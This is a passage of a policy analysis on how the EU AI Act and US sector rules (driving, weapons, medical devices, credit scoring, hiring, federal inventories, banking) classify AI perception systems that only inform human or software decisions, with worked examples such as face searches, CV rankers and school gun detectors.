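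Providers and deployers of unlisted systems have few duties under the Act. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and some transparency rules may apply. There is a good case for leaving most systems unlisted. With a fixed list, companies know which rules apply to them, and regulators can ignore the many classifiers that sort parcels or focus cameras. But the list then has to include the classifiers whose mistakes matter.

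### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system whose purpose is on the list if the system performs one of four kinds of minor task. The examples here come from the European Commission.

| Kind of task | Could be exempt | Could not be exempt on this ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural work | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
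| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposing a substantially different answer |
| Finding patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for current cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal rules relevant to a case | Recommending how to decide the case |

All four conditions are based on material influence. A system qualifies only if it does not affect the substance of a decision, and therefore its outcome. The Commission would interpret the conditions narrowly, so that scoring or ranking people or documents counts as more than procedural work, and a specific evaluation of a case counts as more than preparation. That would rule out many perception-only systems, because they produce scores or ranks.

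Suppose an employer receives 500 applications, and software ranks them so that a recruiter can read the top 50. The recruiter is free to reject all 50. The software never rejects anyone, but it decides the outcome for the other 450 applicants because nobody will read their applications. A test based only on who made the final decision would miss this influence, but the Act's test should catch it.

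A system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Merely sorting people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict who will do a job well would be.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. An authority can demand the written assessment, overrule it and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and shortened the registration form. Providers still name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons or list the countries where they sell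 the system. A journalist or a rejected applicant can therefore learn which condition a provider claimed, but not why the provider thinks the system meets it.

A more serious weakness is that the written assessment does not have to include any measurement of influence. Under the draft, it should describe the system's purpose, why the purpose is on the list, which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. The mammogram experiment described earlier measured influence by giving radiologists both right and wrong suggestions. A provider could run a similar test with its own users before declaring that its system has no material influence.

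One of the Commission's examples shows why such a test is needed. An online exam supervisor suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The draft treats this as improving finished human work, so the system could be exempt.

That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which requires that an improvement not affect the rights or position of the person concerned. A suspicion isn't a finished decision, and a report that confirms it could lead to an investigation of the student. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that a supervisor would give the report considerable weight. If the system evaluates the student's reliability from personal data, it may also be profiling. A court could easily disagree with the Commission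 on this example.

### Systems made of several parts

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a system into harmless-looking pieces. The face search described at the start, for example, consists of a detector, an embedding network and a comparator. The provider could argue that the detector only crops a picture, which is a narrow procedural task, and that the embedding network only changes the format of the data.

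The European Commission rejects this approach. It treats the parts as one system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, and an exemption for one part does not extend to the rest. A part can stay exempt only if it is separable and does not shape or supply outputs that influence individual cases. An embedding network used in a police search does not meet this condition, because the search ranking depends almost entirely on its embeddings.

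This rule fits the evidence on pipelines better than one applied to each model alone. It would apply to two weapon detectors that pass every test separately but make the same mistakes, provided their combined purpose was on the list. It also covers AI agents, so a company couldn't exempt a classifier by arguing that a different program carries out the action.

The rule still depends on what someone intended. It works well when one company designs the whole pipeline or a buyer deliberately combines products for a listed use, but less well for the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues described, such as a department that starts using another team's scores without telling anyone. Legally, the department may have created a high-risk system, but nobody will assess or document it if nobody knows it exists.

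### Safety components

Annex III mainly covers harm to people's rights and opportunities. The other route into the high-risk tier covers physical danger from products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Whether a tumour detector qualifies therefore depends partly on its class as a medical device.

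A safety component doesn't have to act. According to the European Commission, detecting a situation that could injure someone is a safety function. For example, a camera system in a lift might only report whether there is a hand between the doors, while a separate controller stops them. The camera system still has a safety function because its purpose is to prevent injury.

Whatever its purpose, a system can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The Commission counts false positives, false negatives and misclassifications as failures, as long as the danger is more than theoretical. Its example is software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Efficiency isn't a safety function, but the software is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire.

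This second test matters a great deal for perception because a provider has considerable control over how it describes a product's purpose, but much less over what happens when the product makes a mistake. It is the closest the Act comes to a test of where an output goes and what harm a wrong one could do.

The 2026 amendment was meant to narrow the definition of "safety component". The European Parliament and Council considered the original definition, which the draft guidelines quote, so unclear that it risked classifying systems as high-risk without good reason. The amended Article 3(14) keeps both tests but adds that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property.

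New paragraphs in Article 6 then exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The exclusion should therefore cover software that only learns when a household likes its heating on, but not the gas appliance software. The new definition changes less for perception systems with dangerous failures than the amendment's stated aim might suggest.

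The amendment made two larger changes. First, if a product needs outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference, that assessment no longer makes its AI high-risk. Second, the amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must now write requirements for systems such as a camera that detects workers in a factory vehicle's path into the separate machinery rules. Those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028. They are supposed to give the same level of protection as the Act, but whether they do will depend on their wording.

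Annex III has a separate entry for critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in road traffic, digital networks and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission comes close to exempting systems that only inform from this entry. Its draft excludes software that is merely "supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented", such as a platform that analyses traffic but does not directly change how traffic is managed.

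This part of the draft may be too narrow. It would count a system as a safety component of infrastructure only if it performs a safety function, which leaves out systems whose failure would endanger people. Suppose a gas company uses a camera system to read pressure gauges and plan its deliveries, and engineers come to rely on it to notice dangerous pressure. The system might count as purely informational under the draft, but it would be a safety component under the amended Act if its failure would endanger people. The Act outranks the guidelines, but the classification is uncertain until the Commission or a court resolves the conflict.

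The safety route also covers some AI that monitors other AI, because a system that supervises another system with a safety function is itself a safety component. But Annex III has no general entry for monitors or reward models. A language model that labels an office agent's conduct as safe or unsafe would probably not be high-risk, even if it were the only check on the agent.

### When the rules apply

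The bans on emotion recognition at work and on live face recognition by police have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
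| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that sells at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For example, a company that first sold its CV ranker in November 2027 could still sell identical copies to private employers in 2032, while a competitor that started in January 2028 would have had to comply from its first sale. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

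It is uncertain what counts as a significant change for a perception system. D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining can alter how a model behaves in new conditions without changing its test score. Moving a threshold leaves the model untouched but can greatly change the results, as the UK police chiefs' adjustment did. If neither counts as a change of design, an older system could become much more or less dangerous without losing its protection.

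### Stated purpose and later use

Providers could try to avoid a law based on intended purpose by describing a product vaguely or ruling out high-risk uses in the small print. The European Commission anticipates both. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. Excluding a use in the terms of service doesn't help if the provider's advertising or examples promote it.

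Under Article 25, a buyer who changes a system's purpose becomes its provider if the change makes the system high-risk. A company also takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

Suppose an employer buys a document search tool that compares texts by their embeddings, and the personnel department enters a job description to find the most similar CVs. The employer has probably now become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, with the testing and documentation duties that involves, though the person who typed the job description may not know it.

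The new provider will need information that only the original supplier has. The amended Act requires the original supplier to share technical documents, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give access for testing. But these duties don't apply if the supplier clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. It would be unfair to make a supplier responsible for every use it has ruled out, but this exemption leaves the employer responsible for a model whose maker doesn't have to explain it. The employer can still test the model from outside, for example by changing the names on CVs and comparing the rankings.

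Suppliers of components for high-risk systems have a separate duty to agree in writing what information and help they will provide. This duty does not cover components offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Whether a model is general-purpose matters for perception systems because many depend on a large model that someone else trained.

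The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform many different tasks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give a simpler indicative test. A model is likely to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

A large vision encoder, which turns pictures into embeddings, can do none of those things. A common estimate of the computing used to train a model is

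$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of pieces of data it processes in training. For an encoder, a piece of data is a small patch of a picture. If an encoder has 5 billion adjustable values and processes 4 trillion patches, training takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. The encoder would exceed the threshold for computing but fail the test for what it generates, even if other companies used it to find tumours, recognise faces and inspect crops.

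The test is only indicative, so a regulator could still decide that this encoder meets the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. But the encoder's developer could argue that producing embeddings is a single task. The classification matters to companies that build on encoders. Pathology encoders, for example, often place images close together because they come from the same hospital, and a company that builds a cancer detector on such an encoder needs to know about that fault. If the encoder is free, open-source and not general-purpose, the Act may not require anyone to tell the company.

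### Faces at gates and clothes on cameras

The Act's definition of remote biometric identification excludes verification, which compares a person with one stored record to confirm a claimed identity. Examples include unlocking a phone and checking a traveller's face against their passport photograph. The exclusion makes sense because a single comparison gives one chance of a false match, and the person is present to object to a mistake.

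The European Commission's draft also excludes some systems that compare each face with a whole list. Under the draft, a camera that detects banned fans at a stadium entrance doesn't count as remote, because people must actively step in front of it to get in. The same reasoning covers an entry check against a list of terrorism suspects at a fenced public event, provided that signs explain the check and visitors have to face the scanner.

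The exclusion doesn't depend on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a stadium has a list of 1,000 banned fans, and the chance that an innocent visitor matches a given fan on it is one in a million. By the formula given earlier for lookalikes in a police database, each innocent visitor has about a 0.1% chance of at least one false match, so 40,000 of them would produce about 40 false alerts. A ceiling camera that took equally good pictures would also produce about 40, but the system would be high-risk.

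Supporters of the distinction can reply that the category is mainly about surveillance. A hidden camera might let the authorities secretly track people across a city, but a visible gate doesn't. But the Commission also justifies the category by the danger of inaccurate and discriminatory results, which also exists at the gate, where someone who wants to see a match has little choice but to face the scanner.

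Whether a police search counts as remote also depends on where the picture came from. If officers photograph a suspect in custody and compare the photograph with a database, the search isn't remote, because under the draft the suspect counts as actively involved, whereas comparing a still from a shop's camera with the same database is a remote search. Custody photographs are usually sharper, so accuracy gives some reason to treat those searches more lightly. A product sold for both kinds of search would still be high-risk, because its intended purpose includes remote searches.

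The limit to biometric data leaves a stranger gap, because the draft excludes software that follows a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by clothing colour and body outline. Many people in a crowd may wear a blue jacket, so this software could easily lead officers to the wrong person. Following the suspect by face would usually be more accurate, but it would count as high-risk if the software compared faces with a database. Faces deserve extra privacy protection because they reveal more about someone and can't be taken off, but the less reliable method should still have to meet some requirement for accuracy.

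### Four products

The table applies the amended Act and the draft guidelines to four products, assuming each goes on sale after the new dates.

| Product | Use listed in Annex III | Exemption for minor tasks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police face search using a shop camera's footage | Remote biometric identification | Very unlikely, because it ranks people | High-risk |
| CV ranker built on embeddings | Recruitment | No, because it evaluates applicants | High-risk |
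| Number-plate reader | None | Not needed | Not high-risk, but uncertain if software uses the readings to profile drivers |
| School gun detector | None | Not needed | Probably not high-risk, but uncertain if it infers intentions or sends police automatically |

Police face searches are the clearest case. According to the European Commission, police don't need a judge's permission for an initial identification of the person in a picture. When they use face recognition to find out where a particular suspect is or has been, they must request authorisation no later than 48 hours after starting. They must record each use in the case file and regularly report their use to the authorities that supervise AI and data protection. These reports could help show how many searches police run, a number missing from the American evidence on wrongful arrests.

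The Act also forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. This would prohibit an arrest like the one Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges in Kentucky. It might not have protected Robert Dillon, because the manager had also picked his picture from a lineup, so police could say they had not relied "solely" on the software. Detroit's rule is stricter on this point because it does not accept a lineup as sufficient support for a match.

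The draft guidelines give a misleading example of a search result, a "score 8/10 that this is Person A". An officer could easily read this as an 80% chance, but the National Academies warned that a similarity score is not a probability. The final guidelines would be safer without this example.

The CV ranker is nearly as clear. The Commission's examples of high-risk recruitment systems include software that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces a list such as the "top 5 candidates". The system is high-risk even if recruiters are free to ignore the ranking, because the ranking is a main input to their decision. A tool that only converted CVs to a common format could be exempt.

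An employer that builds its own ranker from a free embedding model would be the provider, and would have to find problems such as the effect of applicants' names on the rankings. Nobody outside the company would have to approve the system before it was used. Being listed in Annex III can trigger an assessment by an outside body only for biometric uses.

The number-plate reader is outside the list because it identifies vehicles, not people. A misread character can still send officers after the wrong driver, and the high-risk rules would not require the provider to measure how often that happens. The Commission recognises a different danger, that someone could use stored readings to reconstruct where people travel. Police software that used those journeys to predict which drivers were likely to be criminals would probably be high-risk because it profiles people. The plate reader might then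 become part of that high-risk system, depending on how closely the two were connected and what their providers intended.

The school gun detector shows the largest gap between the classification and the known harm. The education entry covers software that detects cheating during tests, but the draft expressly excludes software that watches corridors and cafeterias for bullying or other behaviour. The law enforcement examples also exclude weapon detectors and software that recognises a physical position suggesting someone is holding a weapon. At Kenwood High School, the inspector general found that the detector had reacted to the position and angle of a student's hand.

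The safety-component rule probably doesn't cover the detector either. The detector is meant to protect people, but software added to ordinary security cameras isn't normally part of a product that needs outside assessment for health and safety reasons.

Small changes could alter the classification. The draft treats police body cameras as emotion recognition, and therefore high-risk, if they flag an "aggressive posture" to assess whether someone is likely to fight. It excludes software that only detects a fighting stance. The two classifiers could use the same video and flag the same people, so the risk tier may depend on whether the provider claims to detect a posture or an intention. A school system that claimed to detect violent intentions could be high-risk, or illegal if the exception for safety reasons did not apply. Annex III also lists systems that dispatch emergency services, which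 might cover a detector that called the police without waiting for staff.

If an EU school bought a detector like Kenwood's and none of these complications applied, the detector's provider would not have to register it or explain why it wasn't high-risk. A provider that exempts a harmless tool for sorting school applications must do both, because the tool's area of use is on the list. The school would still have to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the European Parliament and Council weakened that duty in 2026 and specified that it doesn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge. That matters because a detector like Kenwood's depends on staff handling its alerts correctly.

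The Act provides for an annual review of Annex III, and the Commission can add uses that meet the Act's conditions. It could add weapon detectors whose alerts lead to armed police responses, without making every object detector high-risk. To justify the addition, it would need evidence of false alerts and their consequences, but the high-risk rules don't currently require providers or schools to collect it.

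## Where do sector rules and other laws draw the line?

The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by intended purpose. Other rules use different criteria, so a perception system not covered by one rule may face strict duties under another.

| What triggers oversight | Example | Treatment of a perception-only system |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a vehicle | SAE driving-automation levels | The software has no level of its own, and a feature that only warns is Level 0 |
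| Selecting and engaging a target | US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Inside a weapon, it needs testing but not senior approval; outside one, the directive doesn't apply |
| Medical importance of the information | US and EU medical-device rules | Software that analyses scans for diagnosis is a regulated device |
| Influence on a decision about a person | GDPR Article 22, Colorado and California rules, US federal "high-impact" policy | Depends on how much the decision relies on it, and each rule has its own test |
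| Being a statistical model | US bank guidance | Included, with more checks where more depends on it |

### Driving a car

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels in the 2021 edition of its scale. A car is at Level 0 if the driver does all the driving, even if the car gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. A Level 4 system needs no driver under the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever a person could.

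Levels 2 and 3 differ largely in whether the driver or the system has to watch the road. But the level describes how the manufacturer meant to divide the work between them, not how well the car detects a pedestrian. A blind-spot warning is Level 0, although a driver who sees no warning may pull into the path of a motorcycle.

SAE presents its levels of driving automation as descriptions, not measures of risk, so problems arise when regulators attach duties to them. An NHTSA order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes of cars that were using automation at Level 2 or above. A missed blind-spot warning doesn't make a crash reportable under the order. NHTSA relaxed some reporting deadlines in 2025 but kept the Level 2 boundary.

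A US safety standard for automatic emergency braking avoids the problem by testing how the car behaves. The version NHTSA adopted in 2024 requires a car to avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness, and not to brake hard for a steel plate lying on the road. Emergency braking is only Level 0, but the test covers the whole pipeline from camera to brakes and checks for both missed hazards and false alarms. Such a test could have exposed the braking delay in the Uber crash.

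### Choosing a target

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, with exceptions such as some supervised systems that defend bases against incoming attacks.

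A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets. Its software may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank them and decide when to fire. The weapon needs no senior approval under the directive, even though a wrong label could lead to someone's death. The military must still test it under realistic conditions and give it an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The department's rules must also require officials to document why a weapon doesn't need senior approval. Many civilian detectors face lighter duties.

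Software outside the weapon is more clearly exempt, because the directive covers only weapon systems. If an analyst uses image software to list enemy vehicles and sends the list to an artillery unit, the software could fall outside the directive, although the same program built into a missile launcher would be covered. If the software labelled a bus as a tank, an operator in either case might reject the target, but only if the picture was clear enough and there was time to look.

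A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the US research institute CSIS, argues that the definition should include the software that selects targets and directs weapons as well as the drone or missile. But its proposed definition covers only systems that can select and engage targets without an operator, so it would still exclude a program that only recommended targets.

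Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller change, because people routinely confuse the existing categories. Tighter definitions would help, particularly because international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but they still wouldn't cover software that only provides information.

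NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." That principle is reasonable for assigning blame, but it doesn't establish that operators can recognise a wrong target. The experiments on automation bias suggest someone should test whether they can.

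### Information for doctors

Medical-device law has long regulated software that only informs. In the US, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software in 2016. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists four criteria that software must meet to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a diagnostic test. It must work with medical information, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation without relying mainly on the software.

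A tumour detector fails the image criterion no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its marks. The rule is nearly the opposite of an exemption for perception, since it can exempt software that recommends a treatment but not software that only marks a scan. The difference makes some sense, because a doctor can compare a recommendation with a published guideline but can't easily trace how a neural network turned a scan into a score.

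The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance on 29 January. Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington finds no fundamental move towards deregulation.

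Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who doesn't expect the guidance to have much effect on traditional radiology AI. Software that analyses images directly is still a device, even if it only removes noise from them. The guidance may create an opening for large language models, however. A model that works from a radiologist's written findings doesn't analyse an image, so it passes the image criterion, although its mistakes could lead to an unnecessary biopsy just as those of image-analysis software could.

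The image criterion therefore catches some fairly harmless software and misses some that matters. The cost predictor that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would pass because it used insurance records, though it might fail another requirement, that a professional can review its reasoning. Whether a sepsis warning passes depends partly on whether repeated readings of pulse and temperature count as a "pattern", which the criterion also covers.

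Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An outside body must assess software in class IIa or above, while makers of most class I software can certify it themselves.

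This comes close to a rule based on the pipeline, because a tumour detector's class depends on what its information could lead a doctor to do. The drawback is that even modest diagnostic software generally needs outside assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Rule 11 to make the class depend more on how serious the patient's situation is, which could move more software into lower classes. A product that dropped to class I could also leave the AI Act's high-risk tier, because the safety route into that tier covers only products that need an outside assessment.

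Both regimes regulate manufacturers much more than hospitals. A manufacturer can show before sale that its detector performs well, but neither regime ensures that clinics measure how often their own doctors catch the detector's mistakes.

### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company that only sells scores might seem outside this rule, because its customers make the decisions.

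After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring agency, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret, and said that its clients decided whom to lend to.

The EU Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank counted as making a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty under these rules to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated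 it.

Under the ruling, Article 22 can apply to a credit scorer even when another company acts on the score. This doesn't ban credit scores, because the article allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or explicitly agreed to by the person, usually with safeguards. In a February 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result.

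"Draws strongly" is hard to measure. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, but its staff would have refused 80 of them without seeing the scores. The scores changed 15 outcomes. Another bank refuses only 30 of 100 such applicants but would have refused 5 without the scores, so the scores changed 25 outcomes. The scores made more difference at the second bank, even though its decisions matched them less often. A regulator would need to know what staff would have decided without the scores to tell whether the scores influenced them or they would have made the same decisions anyway.

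The SCHUFA reasoning might extend to a shop whose guards remove every customer that face recognition matches to a watchlist, if the effect on the customer is significant enough. It does not extend directly to police investigations, which fall under a separate EU directive that similarly restricts solely automated decisions. The exceptions may also widen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

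### Material influence in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly replaced the state's 2024 AI law with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, classifications or other information that helps someone make a decision about an individual, so a system isn't exempt just because its output is a label.

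The duties apply if the output "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or classifying. A program that ranks CVs would normally meet both conditions, even if the recruiter was free to ignore the ranking. The state's attorney general may issue rules with examples and objective indicators of influence, which would help because the definition doesn't specify how to measure it.

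The exclusions remove much of the perception that has caused documented harm:

| System | Why the new duties probably don't apply |
|---|---|
| Police face search | Policing is not on the list of decisions |
| Shop watchlist | Entering a shop is not on the list, and the law excludes fraud prevention |
| Tumour detector | The law's main duties don't apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees |
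| Hospital cost predictor | Most health-care organisations are exempt from the main duties |
| School gun detector | A police search is not a decision about access to education |

Another exclusion covers tools that a person uses solely to organise or route information for human review. If a benefits office used software to sort claims into "routine" and "suspicious", the supplier could say that the software only routes claims, even though people whose claims are marked suspicious wait longer and face harder questions. But a similar exclusion in the same law does not apply to any system whose classification materially influences an outcome, so a court might have to decide which provision prevails.

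Even where Colorado's new law applies, it mostly requires companies to disclose information. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), explains that legislators dropped the 2024 law's requirements for risk management and impact assessments. Developers must still disclose known limitations and the kinds of data they used for training. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology and explain a harmful decision within 30 days.

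A person who receives such a decision can also ask for human review. The law defines meaningful review unusually well. The reviewer must be trained, consider primary evidence, have authority to change the decision and not default to the software's output. But the deployer must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the review comes after the harmful decision. No one has to test in advance whether reviewers catch mistakes. A rejected applicant can, for instance, correct a wrong address, but can't tell from their file alone that the ranking favours certain names.

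The law does cover some parts of a pipeline. A company that designs or markets an embedding model for use in a hiring system counts as a developer, even if another company sells the finished product, but not if its model ends up in such a system without its actual knowledge. This exception is fair to the company, but it leaves the employer to find the model's faults. The law might also take effect late, because the AI company xAI had sued to block the 2024 version, and Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that xAI intended to continue its challenge.

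### A person in the process in California

California has a narrower test for most businesses. The state's privacy agency completed rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply by January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a person's decision.

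Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions are sensible, but they don't require evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that even trained people who are free to disagree often follow a wrong suggestion. A business could therefore meet the conditions and avoid the rules even if its reviewers missed most of the software's errors.

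When a recruiter reads only the applications at the top of a ranked list, it is hard to see how anyone was involved in rejecting the rest, so the rules should arguably apply to those rejections.

California's separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, cover systems that make a decision or help a person make one. The same CV ranker could fall outside the privacy agency's rules because a recruiter reviews every application, but inside the employment regulations because the recruiter uses the ranking. A company that checked only whether a person made the final decision would wrongly conclude that the employment regulations didn't apply.

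### High-impact AI in federal agencies

US federal agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The "principal basis" test is harder to meet than Colorado's "non-de minimis" factor, so software can affect many decisions without being high-impact.

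US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses and classify each use themselves. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the inventories from 2023 to 2025 and found that the classification determines what the public can learn about each use. In 2025, agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring, operator training and appeals only for high-impact uses that were already in operation.

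The researchers matched 272 uses that agencies had classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024 with their 2025 entries. Of these, 228 became high-impact and 44, about one in six, did not. Agencies put 16 of the 44 in a category for uses that are presumed to be high-impact but that the agency has decided are not, which requires a written justification. They moved the other 28 directly to "not high-impact", which requires none, and gave no reason for 18 of them.

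Some reclassifications may have been correct, and the study examined agencies' public answers, not their practices. But the justifications give little reason for confidence. All 32 Justice Department entries in the category that required a justification used the same sentence, which restated the definition. Homeland Security justified one entry by saying that its matches "can only be utilized for investigative leads". Police departments in several of the wrongful-arrest cases described face matches in almost the same words. Calling a match a lead doesn't limit its influence if officers arrest the person it identifies without finding independent evidence.

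Agencies also classified similar systems differently. PATTERN, a tool that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. Das and colleagues found that agencies classified almost half of the tools that sort cases for staff as high-impact. With the rest of these tools, a person still makes each final decision, but the tool affects which cases get close attention.

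A high-impact label doesn't guarantee good answers either. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 high-impact uses in operation (44.9%) and reported established operator training for only 18.1%. The 2025 inventory also dropped a 2024 question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. The answers had helped show where a person was supposed to check the output, though that question alone would be a poor basis for an exemption.

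### Any model in a bank

Oversight of models in banking is much broader. Since 2011, US regulators have expected banks to manage "model risk", the risk of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced the 2011 version. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without such theories.

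A fraud classifier fits this definition, and so probably does a face matcher that checks customers' identities, because its score is a statistical estimate. Neither has to make decisions by itself to be covered. The guidance explicitly includes AI that is neither generative nor agentic, but excludes generative and agentic AI because those systems are new and changing quickly. Advocates of "tool AI" might expect the opposite exemption. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about the excluded systems. Until then, banks have to rely on their general risk controls for them.

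Even when oversight covers every model, the Federal Reserve recommends that banks match the effort they spend checking a model to how complex it is, how much business depends on it and what they use it for. A bank may only need to list an unimportant model and watch for changes that would make it important. For a more important model, the bank should test the design, compare predictions with real outcomes and let independent experts with enough influence challenge the results.

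Several of these checks address faults that an accuracy test would miss. The guidance warns that an accurate, well-built model can still be risky if people misuse it, and recommends further analysis when someone extends a model to a new purpose. It also tells banks to consider risks across models that share data or assumptions. That could reveal shared mistakes like those two weapon detectors make when they use the same embedding. A bank that buys a model should validate it, even if the supplier won't disclose its code.

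The guidance has three serious limits. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws. It also focuses on financial consequences for the bank. If a classifier wrongly freezes a few hundred poor customers' accounts, the bank may lose little money while the customers can't pay their rent. A hospital or police force that copied the guidance would have to assess harm to patients or suspects instead of financial loss.

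### Which triggers catch pipeline risk

Action is the easiest trigger for regulators to apply, because they can usually find out whether software controls a brake or fires a weapon. It is also the worst at catching the risk that a person or another program will act on a wrong label, so it would leave out police face searches, tumour detectors and CV rankers. The emergency-braking standard works better because it tests the car's response, but this kind of test is easiest where one manufacturer controls everything from sensor to brakes.

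Medical rules cover software that only informs, and classification under Rule 11 also depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The rules can do this because medicine has a fairly settled idea of what counts as a diagnosis or treatment. A trigger based on the type of input, like the US image criterion, is simpler but less accurate. Under that criterion, a noise filter for scans counts as a device, but a risk score computed from written records may not.

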